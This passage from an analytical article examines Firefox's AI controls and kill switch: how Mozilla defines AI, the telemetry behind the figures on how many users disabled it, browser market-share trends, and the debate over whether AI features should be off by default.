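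Kontos wrote the September post after some users, who had come to see Waterfox as opposed to all AI, objected to a remark that large language models are useful tools. Kontos replied with a long list of everyday technology that depends on AI research, including spam filters, autocorrect, face recognition on phones, noise suppression in calls and weather forecasts. Almost all of it is machine learning built for a single purpose. Kontos argued that rejecting all of it would mean opting out of modern computing.

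The list is a good argument against banning all machine learning, but a less persuasive answer to someone who wants a particular model out of their browser. A person can rely on their bank's fraud detection and still not want software to process their browsing history, because they can judge each use by what it does for them and what data it needs.

Waterfox's line also has unclear cases, because there is no agreed size at which a language model becomes large. Firefox's original image description model includes a small version of GPT-2, and the key points come from SmolLM2, which is also a small language model. Kontos would presumably reject the key points and might accept the image descriptions, though most engineers would now call both language models small.

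The two lines also have different purposes. Kontos decides what to put in Waterfox, so its users don't need to find a switch, but they can't choose a built-in chatbot. Mozilla includes the features and decides which ones the switch will hide. It can use a broader definition because people who disagree can unblock a feature.

### Whether the definition suits Mozilla

A skeptic could argue that Mozilla benefits from a narrow definition. It can advertise a switch that turns off AI while continuing to develop history search and machine learning in the address bar. Some of what stays on also has commercial value. The address bar can show sponsored suggestions, and Google has long paid Mozilla to be Firefox's default search engine. Leaving search engines out of the AI controls avoids a conflict with that deal.

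Some Firefox users suspected the opposite, that Mozilla's definition is too broad and that the breadth suits Mozilla. After the release of Firefox 148, a reader commenting on GamingOnLinux (2026) thought Mozilla had done itself a disservice by using the label "On-Device AI", since few people object to local machine learning. Another called the label "underhanded", because it made people who oppose AI look unreasonable for rejecting translation and accessibility features.

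Mozilla's choices give some support to a more generous reading. It could have left out translation, which is popular and which its chief executive describes as machine learning, and it could have used its own rule to exclude tab suggestions. In both cases it gave users more control than it had to. History search is the strongest evidence for the skeptics, because there Mozilla followed its rule strictly and users got less control.

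The main reply to the skeptics is that a switch covering all machine learning would disable ordinary functions. Someone who wanted to get rid of chatbots might find that the address bar suggests pages less accurately. Even the language detector Firefox uses to recognize a page in a foreign language is a kind of classifier. Most people who turn on the switch probably don't want to lose these functions, and many would never connect the loss to an AI setting.

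This is a good argument against including everything in the switch, but it doesn't explain why the AI controls page has no menus for the excluded features. Mozilla directs people to separate settings and help articles for those features on its support page. It could put the same links on the AI controls page, where people go to turn off AI. History search could have its own menu, since it already has a preference that turns it off without affecting the rest of the address bar.

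## How many people used the controls, and the dispute over the default

In the months after Firefox 148 came out, about 1 percent of users turned AI off completely and 3 percent turned off particular features, according to Enzor-DeMeo's essay of August 2026. The essay doesn't include exact dates or Mozilla's method for calculating the shares.

Enzor-DeMeo had already given CNET the same figures by 16 June, when PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on the interview, so they cover at most the first 16 weeks. Either little changed over the summer or the essay repeated the older numbers. He also told CNET that the switch was "honestly on the roadmap" before the backlash, as quoted in The Next Web's *Firefox's AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it*.

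Firefox has about 200 million monthly active users, according to Mansfeld and Inden's slides, *A Browser's Perspective* (2026). One percent of that is about 2 million people, and 3 percent is about 6 million. The two groups are separate in both news reports, so the total is about 8 million.

These conversions are rough. PiunikaWeb wrote that the 1 percent covers phones as well as computers, but the phone controls had been out for only four weeks by then. If Mozilla counted everyone who uses Firefox on a phone, the share on desktop was probably higher.

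The Next Web wrote that the other 96 percent "left everything on". Most of them probably hadn't turned much on, because most of the features are opt-in. The 96 percent includes people who use the chatbot every day and people who have never noticed it. Enzor-DeMeo didn't say how many people had opted in to any of the features.

### How Firefox counts

According to Mozilla's code from March 2026, Firefox records whether the switch is on or off and logs an event each time someone changes it.

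Firefox 148 counted use of the switch but had no common way to count use of the individual menus. Mozilla's *Add granular telemetry for AI Controls preference changes* (2026) added similar records for the menus, starting with Firefox 149. People who blocked a feature in 148 should still appear in the data after updating, because Firefox also records which features are currently blocked.

The next table applies the rules in Mozilla's March test to several kinds of user.

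| What the user did | Switch recorded as | Features recorded as blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Turned on the switch | On | All |
| Turned on the switch, then enabled one feature | On | All but that one |
| Blocked every feature from its own menu | Off | All |
| Turned the switch on, then off again | Off | None |
| Changed only the older preferences in about:config | Off | Probably none |

"Turned AI off completely" could therefore mean several things. If Mozilla counted switches that were on, the 1 percent includes people who later enabled a feature and leaves out those who blocked everything one menu at a time. If it counted each time someone turned the switch on, the figure includes people who used it only briefly.

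### Who is missing from the count

Firefox classes its records of the AI controls as interaction data, which users can stop it from sending. Mozilla's *Manage daily usage ping data collection settings in Firefox* describes a separate setting for the daily message that Mozilla uses to count users. Someone can therefore turn on the switch, send no record of it and still be counted as a user. Such people either lowered the share or were left out of the calculation, depending on which user count Mozilla divided by.

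People who turn off data collection are probably more likely than others to turn off AI, so the true share is probably above 1 percent. If they make up a tenth of all users, and 10 percent of them use the switch compared with 1 percent of everyone else, the true share would be 1.9 percent. For it to reach 10 percent, 91 percent of them would have to use the switch. The missing data could easily double the figure but is unlikely to make it large.

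The count probably also misses people who had turned off AI before the switch existed. julienw had warned Mozilla's developers that users were "fiddling with prefs directly". Someone who had already changed the twelve preferences UbuntuHandbook listed had little reason to open the new page. There are no figures for this group, but it is probably small, since most people never open about:config.

### Users who left for other browsers

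The figures don't include people who stopped using Firefox. In stef's thread about the Nightly test, a retired engineer who had used Firefox from the start said they were moving to LibreWolf. Another person, who had left Chrome for Firefox 10 or 12 years earlier, was also moving to LibreWolf and wrote, "It's not hate, it's sorrow and pity." A third boycotts companies that use AI. The switch was unlikely to keep people like these, because they object to Mozilla working on AI at all.

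Another person in the thread, who reads and annotates large amounts of web content, had the opposite complaint. They said Firefox wasn't their default browser only because it lacked deeper AI integration.

It is hard to tell how many people left. Two companies that measure web traffic both found that Firefox's share of desktop browsing fell, but by very different amounts:

| Source | Earlier share | Later share | Relative change |
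|---|---|---|---|
| Statcounter | 5.88% (May 2025) | 3.79% (May 2026) | −36% |
| Cloudflare Radar | 8.04% (third quarter of 2025) | 7.40% (third quarter of 2026) | −8% |

The Statcounter figures come from TechSpot's *Firefox has an ambitious new roadmap* (2026), which concludes that Firefox was losing millions of users a month. The Cloudflare figures come from TechnologyChecker's *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026* (2026), which notes that neither source counts people.

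Mozilla's public data don't fit TechSpot's conclusion. Another PiunikaWeb article (2026) found that monthly users were largely stable and daily users were increasing. A Mozilla engineer argued on Reddit that Statcounter misses many Firefox users because ad blockers treat it as a tracker. PiunikaWeb replied that people use ad blockers in other browsers too. The engineer's argument also explains a low share better than a falling one, unless ad blocking became more common in Firefox during the year.

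None of this shows how many people left because of AI. PiunikaWeb described the decline as gradual, with no sudden drop in recent months, and suggested other reasons for leaving, such as Chrome's extensions and the look of newer browsers. But totals can stay stable while people leave if new users replace them.

If the whole 8 percent drop in Cloudflare's data consisted of people who left over AI and would otherwise have used the switch, adding them back would raise the share who used it from 1 percent to about 9 percent. Even under this extreme assumption, most users would fall outside the group that wanted no AI.

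In October 2026, Mozilla began a campaign to win back former users that criticizes tracking, personalized advertising and unwanted AI features, according to Tech Times UK's *What Happened to the Internet?* (2026). Mozilla was offering control over AI as a reason to return to Firefox, ten months after people had threatened to leave over AI.

### Why so few people used the switch

The simplest explanation is that most people don't mind the features. In *I know you don't want them to want AI, but…*, the technology writer Dash (2025) predicted this a month before the backlash. Dash urged Mozilla to add a button that shuts off all AI, but expected only "a tiny percentage" to want it. Dash argued that people on technical forums assume everyone shares their dislike of AI, when hundreds of millions choose to use it.

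The prediction was right about the numbers but not necessarily about the reason. People can use ChatGPT's website every day and still not want a chatbot built into their browser.

The Next Web suggested that most people who had asked for a kill switch either didn't follow through or found some features worth keeping. The figures can't establish this, because they cover all Firefox users, and only a tiny part of them complained. stef's thread had 138 replies, while about 2 million people used the switch, so the 1 percent would look the same even if every critic had turned it on.

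Another explanation is that most people never open the AI controls page. Enzor-DeMeo gave no figure for visits to the page, so the 1 percent could mean that half of the people who saw the switch turned it on, if only 2 percent of users saw it, or that almost everyone declined, if all users saw it.

Browser choice screens in the European Union suggest that asking people to choose affects which browser they use. The screens ask phone users to pick a browser instead of keeping the one already installed. PC Gamer reported that six million more people were using Firefox because of the new rules, and that use of DuckDuckGo's browser on Android had risen by 40 percent. Many of these people switched only when a screen asked them to choose, though they could have done so at any time.

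Some users also had less to object to, since several non-English versions of Firefox show only two of the menus.

The people who did change something are more informative, since they must have found the controls. If the two groups are separate, three out of four turned off particular features without using the switch. That suggests most of them objected to certain features more than to AI in general. People more often turned off features closer to generative AI, but Enzor-DeMeo gives no numbers for individual features. The chatbot also has the most buttons and menu items, so people may have blocked it more often because they saw it more.

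Enzor-DeMeo's essay concludes that "having a way out" matters most, even to people who don't take it. It doesn't infer that people love AI, and it cites a 2026 Pew survey in which about half of American adults used AI chatbots but 59 percent weren't confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

That is plausible. People may prefer a subscription they can cancel at any time, even if they never cancel it. But low use of the switch isn't evidence for this claim, because Mozilla could have drawn the same conclusion if 30 percent had used the switch. Surveying users about whether the switch made them trust Firefox more would be a better test.

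### Whether AI should be off until the user asks for it

A new installation of Firefox blocks nothing, and many people in stef's thread thought it should be the other way around. Their proposals went different distances:

- One person wanted a single question about whether AI may use data about their browsing. The answer would start at "No", with every feature grayed out until the user changed it.
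- Another suggested a one-time pop-up, with AI staying off for anyone who declined.
- A third wanted Firefox to ask during setup whether AI features should be Available or Blocked, and perhaps which ones to enable.
- A fourth thought the features should have been an extension, so that people who didn't install it would have no AI code at all.

Mozilla's position is that people who want AI can use it and everyone else can use the controls, which the head of Firefox repeated in Thurrott's *Ajit Varma on the Future of Firefox and the Open Web*. According to stef, the Available state is meant to let people discover a feature before opting in. Another participant defended Mozilla by pointing out that the features were already optional before the new page.

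That doesn't address objections to the buttons and prompts themselves. One tester predicted that users would consider themselves "already opted in the moment the feature is available".

The published figures don't settle that disagreement, because someone annoyed by a button may ignore it instead of looking for a way to block it. It would be more useful to know how many people agree when Firefox shows them the consent screen for tab groups or key points. If most decline, few of the people who see the buttons benefit from them.

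The figures give more support to Mozilla's other argument, that people don't find hidden features. Only about 4 percent of users blocked anything, even though the switch had been in the news for months. If Mozilla had blocked every feature by default, few people would probably have gone to the same page to unblock one, so most would have lost translation, which Enzor-DeMeo says most people found valuable.

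Some critics explain the 1 percent by saying that people never open Settings. If they are right, blocking AI by default would come close to removing it for everyone. Some of them would welcome that, but Mozilla would still be making the choice for most users, as it does with the current default.

In Techlore's *Is Firefox AI Private?*, Adam Fishman, Mozilla's vice president of product, gave another reason not to reject all AI when he asked opponents to imagine being blind and needing image descriptions. This is a good general point but a weak defense of the current default, because the desktop feature helps people who make PDFs, not blind people who read them.

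Asking users when they first start Firefox avoids the problem with both defaults, because they would see the choice without having to look for it. It would also give Mozilla a much better idea of what they want. Existing users have already been through setup, so Firefox would have to ask them another way, perhaps after an update.

The question would be hard to word because someone who answers "no" to AI may not realize that this includes translation, and, as Enzor-DeMeo notes, people don't agree on what AI means. Many people would also click through the question to start browsing, so whichever answer Mozilla preselected would become the new default.

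Mozilla could avoid some of this by leaving translation visible and asking only about the features people block most often. It has counted blocks for each feature since Firefox 149, so it should already know which those are.
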